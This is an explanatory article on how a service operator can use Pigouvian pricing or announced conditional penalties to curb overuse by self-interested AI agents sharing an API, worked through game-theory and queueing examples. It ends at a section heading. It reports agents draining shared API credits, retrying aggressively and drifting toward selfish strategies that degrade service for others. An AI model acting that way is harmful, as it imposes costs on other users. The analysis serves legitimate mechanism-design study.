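# Conditional intervention and Pigouvian pricing as ways to steer self-interested AI agents that share a service

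## What goes wrong when self-interested AI agents share a service?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in a loop. It plans a step, calls a tool or a remote service, reads the result and plans the next step. Agents working for different people often use the same service, such as a model provider's API (the interface other programs use to send it requests), a code-hosting site or a pool of processors. Each agent does better at its own task by using the service more, but past some point the extra use makes the service worse for everybody. The operator, who runs the service and sets its rules, can charge for that harm (a Pigouvian price), or can announce a limit and degrade service only when an agent exceeds it (conditional intervention). Economists have discussed Pigouvian pricing since the 1920s. Jaeok Park and Mihaela van der Schaar, two electrical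 engineers at UCLA, developed much of the theory of conditional intervention for communication networks from about 2010.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Many AI assistants, each with a different user, share one API. Each assistant can send requests as fast as its task allows or hold back. If too many send requests quickly, the API throttles traffic and every request takes longer. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to agree on a norm, and they make decisions too quickly for users to approve each one.

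Operators already complain of similar problems. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Claude subscriptions, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* quoted the company's explanation that running Claude around the clock in the background was "impacting system capacity for all". The code-hosting site GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to expand its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to prepare for thirty times its current scale. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* links this growth to coding agents. Overload can also trigger retries that prolong it. GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes a traffic peak that overloaded one data centre, after which a bug in client software sent a flood of retries to an authentication endpoint and slowed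 the recovery. GitHub does not blame AI agents for that incident, but agents retry too, and *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) gives aggressive retrying as its example of how single agents can trip an API's global limit and halt a whole system.

### Self-interest without motives

Here, an agent is "self-interested" if it behaves as if it were maximising the success of its own task, ignoring the burden its use of the service places on other agents. The term implies nothing about the agent's inner motives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, likewise use words like "planning" and "competing" for patterns of behaviour and their effects.

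This can happen without anyone instructing an agent to be selfish. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each had the goal of maintaining their own electricity service, and none was told to preserve the reserve they shared. Most deployed agents get their goals in the same way, from a user who describes the task and doesn't mention anyone else who shares the service. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may overlook the health of a shared resource unless its instructions mention it. They give the example of a team of agents within one organisation that shares a pool of API credits, refilled once a day. No single agent gains by saving credits, so the pool runs out long before the refill and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little.

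Self-interest may be a better description of the agents users keep than of any particular model as released. Language models often act cooperatively, and Willis and colleagues found large differences between models in how well groups of them fare. But when they simulated 512 users who copied the set-ups of better-earning peers, the population drifted to selfish strategies and low total payoffs in larger groups.

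Economists call this harm an externality, a cost that one agent's use puts on others and that the agent itself does not bear. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's model, five agents share a resource that is already over capacity. One more unit of use is worth 1 to the agent that takes it and does 1.6 of damage, spread evenly across all five, so the agent bears only 0.32. It gains 0.68 on net, the other four lose 1.28 between them, and the group is 0.6 worse off. Every agent has the same incentive, so each keeps taking more until it hits its own maximum.

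Their solution is to change the agents so that each gives weight to the group's welfare when choosing an action. With these numbers, the weight must be at least 0.85 out of 1. This approach might suit a company running its own team of agents. An operator whose customers bring their own agents usually cannot change those agents' goals, only the conditions under which they use the service.

### Two agents on one API

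Park and van der Schaar (2010), in *Designing Incentive Schemes Based on Intervention*, work through a small example that will serve from here on. Their version has two users of a wireless network who interfere with each other. Read it as two agents on one API. Each agent picks a level of use, $a_1$ or $a_2$, say in requests per second. The quality of service falls as total use rises:

$$Q = 12 - (a_1 + a_2),$$

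and it stops at zero. An agent's payoff is quality times its own use, $Q \times a_i$: the number of requests it sends, multiplied by how much each is worth once delays and failures have taken their toll. Use costs the agent nothing otherwise.

Suppose the second agent uses 4. The first then gets $(8 - a_1) \times a_1$, which is 15 if it uses 3, 16 if it uses 4 and 15 if it uses 5. Its best choice is 4. The same calculation holds for the second agent, so when both use 4, neither can gain by changing its own use alone. Such a set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium. Quality is then $12 - 8 = 4$, and each agent gets $4 \times 4 = 16$.

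Now let both use 3. Quality rises to 6 and each gets $6 \times 3 = 18$. They send fewer requests and both do better. Nor can any other arrangement beat this one in total. Welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, depends only on total use $T$ and equals $T(12 - T)$, which peaks at $T = 6$ with a value of 36. Left alone, the agents reach 32. (No money changes hands yet, so there are no payments to the operator to account for.)

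The better arrangement does not hold on its own. If one agent stays at 3, the other's best reply is 4.5, which raises its own payoff by 2.25 to 20.25 and cuts the restrained agent's by 4.5 to 13.5, less than the 16 it would have had in the free-for-all. Reid and colleagues make the same point about real deployments, where an organisation that configures its agents to hold back soon loses out to others that do not.

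Restricting the agents to the two levels 3 and 4 makes the trap plainer. The table gives one agent's payoff.

| | The other uses 3 | The other uses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Agent uses 4 | 20 | 16 |

Each agent does better by using 4, whatever the other does, yet both would rather get 18 than 16. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory where individually sensible choices lead to a result that everyone likes less.

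The loss from 18 to 16 grows quickly as more agents share the service. *The Theory of Intervention Games for Resource Sharing in Wireless Communications* (Park and van der Schaar, 2011) gives the general formulas: with $N$ agents, each gets $144/(N+1)^2$ if left alone and could get $144/4N$. Ten agents would get about 1.2 each where 3.6 was possible, and a hundred would get roughly 4% of what they could have had. The 2011 paper also describes a second equilibrium, absent from the 2010 paper, that somewhat resembles a service overloaded with retries. If each of two agents can use as much as 12 and both do, quality is zero, and neither gains by cutting back because the other's 12 is enough to keep it there.

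The example is Cournot's model of two competing firms, with quality in place of price and no production costs. Buyers benefit from lower prices when firms overproduce, but nobody in the model benefits from the lower quality when agents crowd an API, so nothing offsets the 4 units of lost welfare.

Researchers first developed the theory for selfish users of wireless channels and internet links, where a station that transmits too often interferes with the others. Early examples include a manager that jams packets and a scheduler that gives priority to traffic flows with lower rates. *Intervention Mechanism Design for Networks With Selfish Users* (Park and van der Schaar, 2010) lists tasks on cloud computers among the possible uses, but it is not about AI agents. Applying the results to language-model agents still needs testing, especially the assumption that an agent knows the operator's rule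 and chooses its best response to it.

### The two remedies

A Pigouvian price, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a charge per unit of use equal to the harm that one more unit does to others, measured at the best overall level of use. Each agent can still use as much as it likes, but it now pays for the harm it does to others. In the example, a charge of 3 per unit reduces each agent's use to 3 units. Even well-behaved agents always pay, so any assessment of welfare has to say whether it counts the payments as a loss or as a transfer to the operator. Many APIs already charge for use, but a price set to cover the operator's costs or earn a profit would match the Pigouvian price only by coincidence.

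Conditional intervention works through a threat. The operator first announces an intervention rule, which specifies how it will respond to whatever it observes. The agents choose their use knowing the rule. The operator then observes, perhaps with errors, and acts as the rule prescribes. Park and van der Schaar say that a rule sustains a target if meeting the target is a Nash equilibrium under that rule. When monitoring is accurate and the agents comply, the operator never has to intervene. In the example, the power to add about half a unit of useless load is enough to keep both agents at 3. This all assumes commitment, meaning that the operator can bind itself to the rule it announced.

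The announcement matters because an intervention gives agents a reason to hold back only if they can foresee it. In its report for June, GitHub (2026) describes resolving an incident by identifying and blocking an anomalous traffic pattern. An emergency block like that reacts to behaviour that has already occurred. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for automatic throttling opaque so that agents cannot game them. That seems right for an emergency block but wrong for a deterrent, although Park and van der Schaar allow that users may learn a rule from experience.

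### Why a fixed cap or slowdown is different

Park and van der Schaar sort interventions by two questions. Does the operator act on the use of the service itself, or through something outside it such as money? They call the first direct and the second indirect, which makes pricing indirect. And if the action is direct, does it respond to what users do? If so it is adaptive, and if the operator fixes it in advance it is constant. Conditional intervention is direct and adaptive. (In their broadest sense of the word, pricing is a kind of intervention too. Here "intervention" always means the direct kind.)

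A fixed slowdown acts directly on the service, but it stays in place even after the agents reduce their usage. Suppose the operator tries to bring the agents down to 3 each by permanently loading the service with 3 units of dummy traffic. Quality becomes $9 - (a_1 + a_2)$, and the agents settle at 3 each. But quality is then only 3, so each agent gets 9, which is half of what the same usage would yield without the dummy traffic and less than the 16 each got with no management. Under a conditional rule, the operator could threaten to add the same 3 units and never add them as long as both agents complied.

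The fixed cap is a harder case because it works perfectly in the example. If each agent is cut off at 3, both get 18. But the cap stays the same whatever the agents do, and it makes higher levels of use impossible, whereas a threat would make them unattractive. An agent that asks for 5 gets 3 and loses nothing by asking, so it has no reason to stop, and on a real service even refusing a request takes some work. A cap also limits use when there is no harm to prevent. If the second agent stops using the service, the first could use 6 and get 36 without harming anyone, but the cap holds it to 27. The operator can avoid this with a conditional rule that does nothing until total use passes 6. A rule that applied whenever either agent passed 3 would still deter the first agent from using 6 when the second is idle.

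## How does a Pigouvian price correct overuse?

The idea behind Pigouvian prices comes from Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou compared what one more unit of resources adds for the person who invests it with what it adds for society as a whole. Self-interested people move resources around until the last unit brings the same private gain in every use. This also evens out the social gains only if private and social gain are identical. Where they differ, Pigou's analysis points to a tax or subsidy that closes the gap, as Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* explains.

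The book also contained a model of two roads, one congested and one clear, which readers have long taken as an argument for road tolls. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, finds that Pigou meant it to show that industries with diminishing returns should pay a tax on their output, and that he was wrong about this. Economists only began using the model to analyse traffic in the 1950s. The charges discussed here go to the operator of a shared service. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, instead consider taxes on AI companies for harms to outsiders, such as higher electricity bills near data centres.

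### The charge in the two-agent example

Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff and $a_i$ for its use. One more unit of use by agent $i$ changes its own payoff and everyone else's. Welfare peaks where these changes add up to zero:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial a_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i} = 0.$$

An agent left to itself considers only the first term and keeps adding requests until that term reaches zero. If it pays a charge $p$ per unit, it stops earlier, at the point where the last unit is worth exactly $p$ to it. To make that the right stopping point, the operator sets

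$$p = -\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i},$$

and calculates the right-hand side at the best overall level of use. This is the Pigouvian price.

In the two-agent example, the second agent's payoff is $(12 - a_1 - a_2) \times a_2$. Each unit that the first agent adds lowers quality by 1, which costs the second agent $a_2$. At the best level $a_2$ is 3, so the Pigouvian price is 3. The first agent now gets

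$$(12 - a_1 - a_2)\,a_1 - 3a_1 = (9 - a_1 - a_2)\,a_1.$$

If the second agent uses 3, this comes to 8 at a use of 2, 9 at a use of 3 and 8 at a use of 4. The first agent therefore chooses 3, and so does the second by the same calculation. The charge also removes the overloaded equilibrium that Park and van der Schaar describe, in which both agents use 12 and quality is zero. An agent in that position would now pay 36 and gain nothing, so it would do better to stop using the service.

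Each agent still gets 18 from the service but pays the operator 9, so whether it ends up better off than before, when it got 16, depends on what happens to the money. The price rises with the number of agents because a larger share of the harm from each request falls on others. With $N$ agents, the price is $6(N-1)/N$, which is 5.4 for ten agents and 5.94 for a hundred.

To set the right price, the operator has to measure the harm at the best level of use, not the current one. When both agents use 4, one more unit from either lowers the other's payoff by 4. If the operator charged 4 per unit on that basis, each agent would cut its use to about 2.7, which is too low. Welfare here would be only slightly below its best level, at 35.6 instead of 36, counting payments as transfers rather than losses.

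### Why the price has to move with load

In the example, quality falls by the same amount with every extra unit. Real servers slow down gently at first and then very quickly. Guo, Jasin and Lin (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification*, price requests to language-model servers with the standard model of a simple queue. Requests arrive at random at an average rate $\Lambda$, the server can handle $\mu$ of them per second on average, and every second that a request spends waiting or in service costs $h$. The total cost per second is then $h\Lambda/(\mu - \Lambda)$. The cost of slightly more traffic is the derivative of this, which splits into two parts:

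$$\frac{h\mu}{(\mu-\Lambda)^2} = \frac{h}{\mu-\Lambda} + \frac{h\Lambda}{(\mu-\Lambda)^2}.$$

The first part is the time the extra request takes, which its sender already bears. The second part is the delay it adds for everyone else, which is the Pigouvian price. The table applies the formula to a server that needs one second per request on average, where each second of delay costs 1.

| Load | Seconds the request itself takes | Seconds of delay it adds for others |
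|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 95% | 20 | 380 |

As load rises from 50% to 90%, traffic less than doubles, but the harm to others grows 45-fold. If the server takes requests in order, an extra one-second request delays everyone behind it by a second, including requests that have yet to arrive, until the server next runs out of work. At 50% load the server is idle half the time, so the delay soon ends. At 90% the queue seldom empties, so the delay reaches many more requests. Guo and colleagues derive the same formula for a server that splits its capacity equally among all current requests, which may be closer to how language-model servers work.

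Suppose now that agents always have more requests to send, and that each request is worth 100 to its sender. With no charge, they keep sending until the delay eats up the whole value of a request. That happens at 99% load, where each request takes 100 seconds and nobody gains anything from the service. The best load is 90%. There a request costs its sender 10 in delay and costs others 90, which together equal its value. A charge of 90 gets the agents to that point. The server handles 9% fewer requests, each takes 10 seconds instead of 100, and welfare rises from zero to 81 per second if payments count as a transfer. (All 81 goes to the operator. If payments count as lost, welfare is still zero.)

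No fixed price suits both the busy hour and a quiet one. In a quiet hour, when requests are worth only 4 each, the best load is 50% and the right charge is 2. Keeping the busy-hour price of 90 would drive away every request and leave the server idle. If the operator instead charged 2 during the busy hour, the queue would barely shorten and each request would take 98 seconds.

Requests also differ in length. In *Regulation of a single-server queue with customers who dynamically choose their service durations* (2020), customers decide how long to occupy the server. The optimal price charges each customer the expected loss that their service imposes on everyone else, so the charge for staying a little longer equals the extra harm it causes. Under this pricing, an AI agent would pay more for a long answer than for a short one, and would pay most for length when others are waiting.

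Guo and colleagues calculate prices for a single organisation that routes all its own jobs. The organisation uses the prices as internal accounting, to decide which model to query and when to stop, and nobody pays them. The model excludes shared external APIs, where other customers' traffic causes much of the delay. In experiments with two types of job and specialist models, taking congestion into account cut total cost by 5.8% on average, and by 24.4% at most, compared with a policy that counted only service time. The average gain is modest, but these figures may understate what a price could do on a shared service, because a central router has no selfish senders to restrain.

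### Searching for the right price

MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, give a general formula for network resources that slow down when crowded, such as a file server or a router. Delay depends on utilisation $Y$, which is total use divided by capacity $K$. The price is

$$p = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial Y},$$

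the cost of the extra delay, added up over all users. Everyone pays the same price per unit. The sum includes the user who sends the request, who already suffers a share of the delay, so the formula charges for that share twice. With many users the error is negligible, as MacKie-Mason and Varian note. With two it is serious. In the running example the formula gives a price of 6 instead of 3, each agent cuts its use to 2, and welfare drops to 32 even with payments counted as a transfer. That is no better than having no price at all.

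MacKie-Mason and Varian's formula suggests a procedure for finding the price, though they don't describe one themselves. The operator measures the harm at the current level of use, charges that amount, lets the agents adjust, and repeats. In the two-agent example, leaving out each agent's own share of the harm, use and the price both start at 4. Use then falls to 2.67, and the operator lowers the price to match. Use rises to 3.11, the operator raises the price to match, use falls to 2.96, and both soon settle at 3.

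The same procedure works badly with a hundred agents. The first measurement gives a price of 11.8, which drives out nearly all use. The next gives 0.2, which brings almost everyone back, and the price keeps swinging for dozens of rounds. An operator that moves the price only halfway towards the measured harm reaches 5.88 in its first step, close to the right price of 5.94. Gradual changes probably matter more for AI agents than for human customers, since many agents could read the same price and react within seconds.

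Wong (2026), in *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption*, adjusts prices by comparing use with a target. After each request, the platform updates an internal price $\lambda$ for each scarce resource, such as processor time:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(C_t - b).$$

Here $C_t$ is what the request used, $b$ is the target rate of use and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The price rises after overuse and falls after underuse, but stays between zero and a ceiling. The platform then offers the product with the highest expected revenue after subtracting the cost of resources at these internal prices. On synthetic data with poor but honestly reported demand forecasts, the method earned 94.8% of what a fully informed seller could have earned. A version that never corrected its forecasts earned 90.8%.

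Wong's aim is revenue, and the model leaves out delays that depend on the queue. A Pigouvian operator could still use the updating rule, but only with the right target. Wong sets the target at capacity minus a small buffer. In the queue example, the best load was 90% in the busy hour and 50% in the quiet one, so a rule that always steered towards full capacity would let in too many requests.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for pricing congestion directly. A flat price per token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes) cannot reflect the harm a request does to others. Two requests with the same number of tokens can cause very different delays, depending on when they arrive, whether they come in bursts and how much earlier work the server can reuse. The paper describes discounts for jobs that can wait as a rough approximation to congestion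 pricing.

In *Agentic AI Systems Should Be Designed as Marginal Token Allocators*, Zhu proposes that operators charge each request for the delay it imposes. Operators would publish separate prices for reading the prompt, generating the answer and holding the conversation in memory, and the price of delay would fall to zero whenever the service had time to spare. Zhu argues that under flat rates, customers pay too little for long prompts and long answers and too much for short prompts. The paper reports no experiment, but it predicts that on a service with flat prices, quality will drop for customers who never send long prompts as other customers' long-prompt traffic grows. Operators could check this prediction in their logs.

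MacKie-Mason and Varian show that a profit-seeking operator would choose the Pigouvian price if many suppliers compete, because customers will pay more for a less crowded service. A monopolist that can also charge a connection fee would do the same if all its customers were alike. If they differ, it may set the price too high or too low. In their example, one customer values a little e-mail highly, and a teenager downloads huge amounts of video without valuing it much. The monopolist may underprice the video so that it can raise the connection fee for both customers, and the e-mail user puts up with the congestion.

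The economist Frank Knight, who debated the two roads with Pigou, expected a private owner of a single congested road to choose Pigou's toll. Salant and Seegert (2018), in *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, find that two or more private toll-setters would do so only in a special case. The few companies that sell the strongest AI models look more like these toll-setters than like a market with many small suppliers.

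*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) defends flat prices from the seller's side. In its model, the seller runs hardware tiers of different speeds, and impatient buyers choose the faster ones. Within a tier, the most profitable price per task doesn't depend on how much a buyer orders. Because this price is set to maximise profit, the tier could still be more crowded than its users would like.

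### How the charge reaches an AI agent

Pigou's argument works when whoever decides how much to use also pays the charge. But an AI agent has no money of its own, and the customer who pays for it may never see its requests. The charge can still influence the agent through the customer's bill, a spending budget in the agent's instructions, or a penalty in its training reward.

A bill changes an agent's behaviour only if it rises with use and the customer reacts to it, for example by choosing a cheaper model, limiting how long the agent runs or moving work to the night. Under a flat subscription, one more request costs the customer nothing. MacKie-Mason and Varian predict that such a service ends up more crowded, and that customers who mind the congestion may leave while a few heavy users who don't mind it remain. Even with a price per token, many customers may not change the settings. *Keep,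 Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. When the price goes up, a user who accepts the default pays more, but the agent reasons just as long as before.

Timing also limits this route. A customer who reads a monthly invoice can respond to the average price or to a published timetable of peak hours, but not to a price that rises 45-fold for twenty minutes. Only the agent acts quickly enough to do that, so it has to know the price before it sends the request. Zhu makes the same point about whole systems, arguing that agents plan as though computing were free if they can't see how much load their requests put on the servers, and that this load then causes delay.

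The simplest way to make an agent take account of the price is to give it a budget, such as "spend no more than five dollars on this task". Unlike a price, though, a budget reduces use only when the agent cannot afford all it wants. Suppose the two agents again face a charge of 3 per unit, and each has a budget of 15 and no other reason to save. Each wants 4 units, which cost 12, so both use 4, exactly as they did without a charge. With a budget of 9, each can afford only 3 units, which gives the best result. But the users who wrote the budgets have then fixed the level of use themselves, and they would have had to know the right level to do so.

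A Pigouvian price can correct overuse only if the agent's instructions make unspent money worth something to it. The agent needs to know how much money a given gain in task success is worth, so that it can skip requests that would help a little but cost a lot. It must also track its spending and cut the right things. Zhu warns that coding agents that save tokens on testing produce cheaper but worse code and leave more work for reviewers. A charge meant to protect other agents could burden the agent's own user in the same way.

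An operator can also signal the load to the agent without charging a price. *BeLLMan* (2025) proposes that a serving system under heavy load instruct the language model to write shorter answers, much as computers send data more slowly when the internet is congested. In that case the operator is instructing its own model, but an agent that works for someone else has no reason to obey such a signal unless ignoring it brings a penalty.

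Training could teach an agent to respond to prices. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, the developer would subtract the charge from the score. The weight given to the charge determines how strongly the agent reacts. If the developer gives the charge a third of its proper weight, a charge of 3 acts like a charge of 1, and the two agents settle at about 3.7 units each instead of 3.

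The price must also vary during training, and the agent must be able to see it. Otherwise the agent learns a fixed level of use that suits the average price, and it will send too little work to an idle server and too much to a busy one. The penalty must also reflect the harm to others. A developer that pays for its own computing already has a reason to train models to use fewer tokens, but those savings may have little to do with the queue on another company's server. The operator of that server can change its prices at any time, but it doesn't control how its customers' agents are trained.

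## How does conditional intervention correct overuse?

A price influences an AI agent only if someone has given the agent a reason to save money. Conditional intervention needs no such reason, because the operator acts on the service itself. The operator can slow an agent's requests, reject some of them or load the service with useless traffic, which makes it harder for the agent to complete its own task.

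### The intervention game

Park and van der Schaar model this as a game in which the operator announces a rule, the agents choose their use independently and at the same time, and the operator observes that use and responds. Once the agents know the rule, they face an ordinary game among themselves, with the operator's response built into their payoffs. The operator can therefore work out, for each rule it might announce, which levels of use would be a Nash equilibrium and how much welfare they would produce. An intervention equilibrium is a rule, together with levels of use that it sustains, that gives the operator at least as good a result as any other such combination. Here the operator's aim is welfare, and its threats involve no payments.

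This definition is optimistic because it assumes that when a rule leaves the agents with several Nash equilibria, they settle on the one the operator likes best. Park and van der Schaar justify this assumption by having the operator recommend a target when it announces the rule, which gives every agent a reason to expect the others to aim for it.

### Which targets can a threat sustain?

Suppose that the operator sees every agent's use exactly. Suppose also that intervention can only hurt. Whatever the agents do, each is best off if the operator does nothing, and one particular intervention, the harshest available, is the worst for all of them. Park and van der Schaar prove that the operator can then sustain a target exactly when every agent prefers meeting it unpunished to its best departure under the harshest intervention. In symbols, the condition is

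$$u_i(\text{none},\, a^*) \;\geq\; u_i(\text{harshest},\, a_i,\, a^*_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every level of use $a_i$ it could choose. Here $a^*$ is the target, and $a^*_{-i}$ means that all the other agents keep to it.

The condition is sufficient because the operator can announce the maximum-punishment rule, which prescribes no intervention at the target and the harshest one at any departure. If the other agents meet the target, an agent that also meets it gets the payoff on the left-hand side, while one that departs gets the payoff on the right-hand side, which is no larger. No agent therefore gains by departing alone.

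The condition is also necessary. Suppose some other rule sustains the target. An agent that meets the target under this rule gets at most the left-hand side, because intervention can only lower its payoff. An agent that departs from the target gets at least the right-hand side, because no intervention is worse for it than the harshest one. Since the rule sustains the target, an agent gets at least as much from meeting it as from departing, so the left-hand side must be at least as large as the right.

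So if any rule can sustain a target, the maximum-punishment rule can too. The operator doesn't have to compare rules. It only has to check which targets pass the test and pick the one with the highest welfare. Park and van der Schaar point out a parallel with repeated games, where players who want to know what cooperation is possible need only consider the most severe punishment for breaking it.

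Even a very destructive threat does not reduce welfare in equilibrium, because every agent is at the target, so the operator does not intervene. This requires accurate monitoring and agents that believe the operator will intervene as announced.

### The threat in the two-agent example

Return to the two agents on one API, where quality is 12 minus total use and the best arrangement is 3 each. Let the operator's device add up to $a_0$ units of useless load when somebody departs from the target. If the second agent stays at 3 and the first departs to $a_1$, the first gets

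$$(9 - a_0 - a_1)\,a_1.$$

An agent that departs from the target does best by using $(9 - a_0)/2$ units, which gives it a payoff of $\left((9 - a_0)/2\right)^2$. Meeting the target gives it 18. The two payoffs are equal when $(9 - a_0)/2 = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, which gives $a_0 \approx 0.51$. Under this threat, a departing agent would do best to use 4.24 units, at a quality of 4.24, and would get 18, the same as for complying. A slightly stronger threat makes departing strictly worse.

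This threat is mild, since quality at the target is 6 and the extra load would remove less than a tenth of it. Even a weaker device that can add only 0.13 units of load lets the operator hold each agent to 3.5. Welfare is then 35, compared with 32 if the agents are left alone and 36 at best. A quarter of the threatened load brings three-quarters of the possible welfare gain because the temptation to depart grows with the square of the restraint the operator asks for. An agent held to 3.5 could gain 0.56 by departing unpunished, and one held to 3 could gain 2.25.

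More agents require a stronger threat. Park and van der Schaar give a formula for the minimum, which in this example is

$$a_0 = 6\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)^2.$$

The operator must be able to reduce quality by 2.8 when there are ten agents and by 4.9 when there are a hundred. Quality at the best level of use is 6 however many agents there are, so the reduction needed for a hundred agents is about four-fifths of it. With a hundred agents, each agent's share of use is only 0.06 units. An agent can gain a great deal by using more than its share, and even under the threat of intervention its best departure is to use ten times its share.

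The condition compares an agent's payoff from complying with its payoff under punishment, not with what it would get if nobody managed the service. A strong enough threat can therefore make an agent accept less than it would get without management. With 2.1 units of load in reserve, the operator could sustain a split in which one agent uses 5 units and the other uses 1. Welfare is still 36, but the second agent gets 6 instead of the 16 it would get without management. A device that can add 12 units can reduce quality to zero whatever the agents do, so it can sustain any target, including very wasteful ones.

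### A penalty in proportion to the excess

The maximum-punishment rule imposes the same penalty for a tiny excess as for a huge one. An AI agent can easily exceed its target slightly, for instance when a tool call fails and it has to repeat a step. Park and van der Schaar acknowledge that a single mistake by a user or the monitoring equipment triggers the full penalty. As an alternative, they propose a rule under which intervention increases with the excess.

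To find how fast it should grow, compare two effects on an agent at the target. Using one more unit would raise its payoff at a rate of $12 - 3 - 2 \times 3 = 3$. Adding one unit of useless load would lower quality by 1, which costs the agent 3 because it uses 3 units. One unit of load for each unit of excess therefore cancels the gain. In general, the right rate for agent $i$ is

$$c_i = -\frac{\partial u_i / \partial a_i}{\partial u_i / \partial a_0},$$

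calculated at the target with no intervention. The rate is high when an agent has much to gain from departing or when the penalty barely affects it.

In the example, the operator adds $a_1 + a_2 - 6$ units of load whenever total use exceeds 6. If the second agent uses 3 and the first uses 3 or more, the first agent's payoff is $(12 - 2a_1)\,a_1$. This falls from 18 at a use of 3 to 17.5 at 3.5 and 16 at 4, so the first agent gains nothing by using more than 3.

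The table shows welfare when one agent exceeds 3 by mistake and the other keeps to 3. It includes a proportional rule with a penalty capped at 0.51 units. This capped rule still sustains the target, because a small excess incurs the proportional penalty and a large one incurs the same 0.51-unit penalty that deters departures under the maximum-punishment rule.

| Rule | Slip to 3.01 | Slip to 3.2 | Slip to 4 |
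|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Maximum punishment, 0.51 units of load | 32.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 |
| Maximum punishment, complete shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional | 35.9 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Proportional, capped at 0.51 | 35.9 | 34.7 | 31.4 |

The more powerful an operator's device, the more the operator stands to lose by using it at full strength. The 0.51-unit threat deters deliberate overuse as well as the shutdown does, and it does far less damage after a slip. The proportional rule does even less damage after a small slip, but without a cap it does more after a large one. With the cap, it does at least as well in every column as any other rule that penalises a slip. In practice the operator would set the cap a little above 0.51, because at exactly 0.51 an agent is indifferent between complying and using 4.24.

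Proportional penalties become harsher as the number of agents grows. With $N$ agents, the rate in this example is $N - 1$ units of load per unit of excess. If one agent out of a hundred exceeds its small share by 10%, the operator adds about 0.6 units of load, and quality falls by a tenth for all hundred agents.

### Equilibria the operator doesn't want

A rule that sustains the target may also sustain other outcomes. Park and van der Schaar describe this problem for a maximum-punishment rule that cuts every agent's payoff to zero. Suppose both agents use 4 and the operator shuts the service down. If the first agent goes back to 3, the shutdown continues because the second still uses 4. Neither agent can end the shutdown alone, so both using 4 is a Nash equilibrium in which each gets a payoff of zero.

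The weaker threat of 0.51 units has a similar flaw. If both agents expect the penalty whatever they do, they settle at about 3.8 each and get 14.7, less than the 16 they would get with no rule. In their 2011 paper, Park and van der Schaar instead have the operator punish only an agent that departs alone. Joint overuse then brings no penalty, but 4 each, the outcome with no rule, remains an equilibrium, so the rule may achieve nothing.

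Proportional rules can fail too. In the example, if each agent uses 9 or more, the useless load keeps quality at zero even if one of them stops entirely. Without intervention, this would happen only if each agent used at least 12. The penalty therefore makes the overloaded equilibrium easier to reach, whereas a Pigouvian price would have removed it.

Park and van der Schaar note that the target gives every agent a higher payoff than these outcomes do, so agents that can choose among equilibria have a reason to choose it. This is reassuring if the agents start near the target. But an operator is most likely to introduce a rule when the service is already overloaded, and agents that react only to current conditions could keep overusing it. A cautious operator would judge each rule by its worst equilibrium, or look for a rule with only one equilibrium.

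Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Intervention in Power Control Games With Selfish Users*, studied this problem for radio transmitters. Transmitting with more power gives a user a clearer signal but drowns out the others, so without intervention all users tend to transmit at full power. When users exceed their target power, an intervention device transmits interference in proportion to the excess. If the device can estimate each user's power separately, has enough power itself, and increases interference steeply enough, the target becomes the only equilibrium. If it can measure only the total, it can still sustain the target as an equilibrium but can rarely rule out others. The paper also proposes leading users to the target through a series of intermediate targets. The operator of an overloaded API could do something similar by lowering its announced limit in stages.

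### Who bears the penalty

Useless load slows the service for everyone, including agents that comply. If one agent raises its use to 3.2 under the 0.51-unit threat, the compliant agent's payoff drops from 17.4 to 15.9. Many services can instead penalise one account. Park and van der Schaar allow for this with a penalty that removes a fraction of one agent's payoff without affecting the others.

In the example, an agent that departs can get at most 20.25 if it isn't punished, so taking away only a ninth of its payoff brings it back to 18. With a hundred agents, the operator would have to take away 96%, which amounts to suspending the agent.

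Individual penalties also remove the trap in which each agent waits for the others to cut back. Suppose the operator cuts off only agents that exceed 3. If both agents are over the limit, either can restore its own service by returning to 3, whatever the other does. However, the operator has to know which agent sent each request, whereas with a common penalty it only needs to measure total use.

Park and van der Schaar also distinguish devices by how they act on the service. One kind, like the device that adds useless load, competes for the resource as if it were another user. In their radio example, two stations share a channel, and a packet gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same time slot. If each station transmits half the time, each succeeds in a quarter of the slots. A station that transmitted all the time would double its own success and leave the other with nothing,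 and if both did so, neither would get anything through. A device that can jam every slot can sustain any pattern of use. To keep each station transmitting half the time, it needs to jam two per cent of slots for every percentage point by which a station exceeds that target.

The other kind of device is a gatekeeper, which controls how the service treats each request. Radio needs a competing device because nobody can stop a station from transmitting. An API operator already controls the agents' access to the servers, so it can delay or refuse requests without wasting processor time on dummy work.

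### Dropping requests from a shared queue

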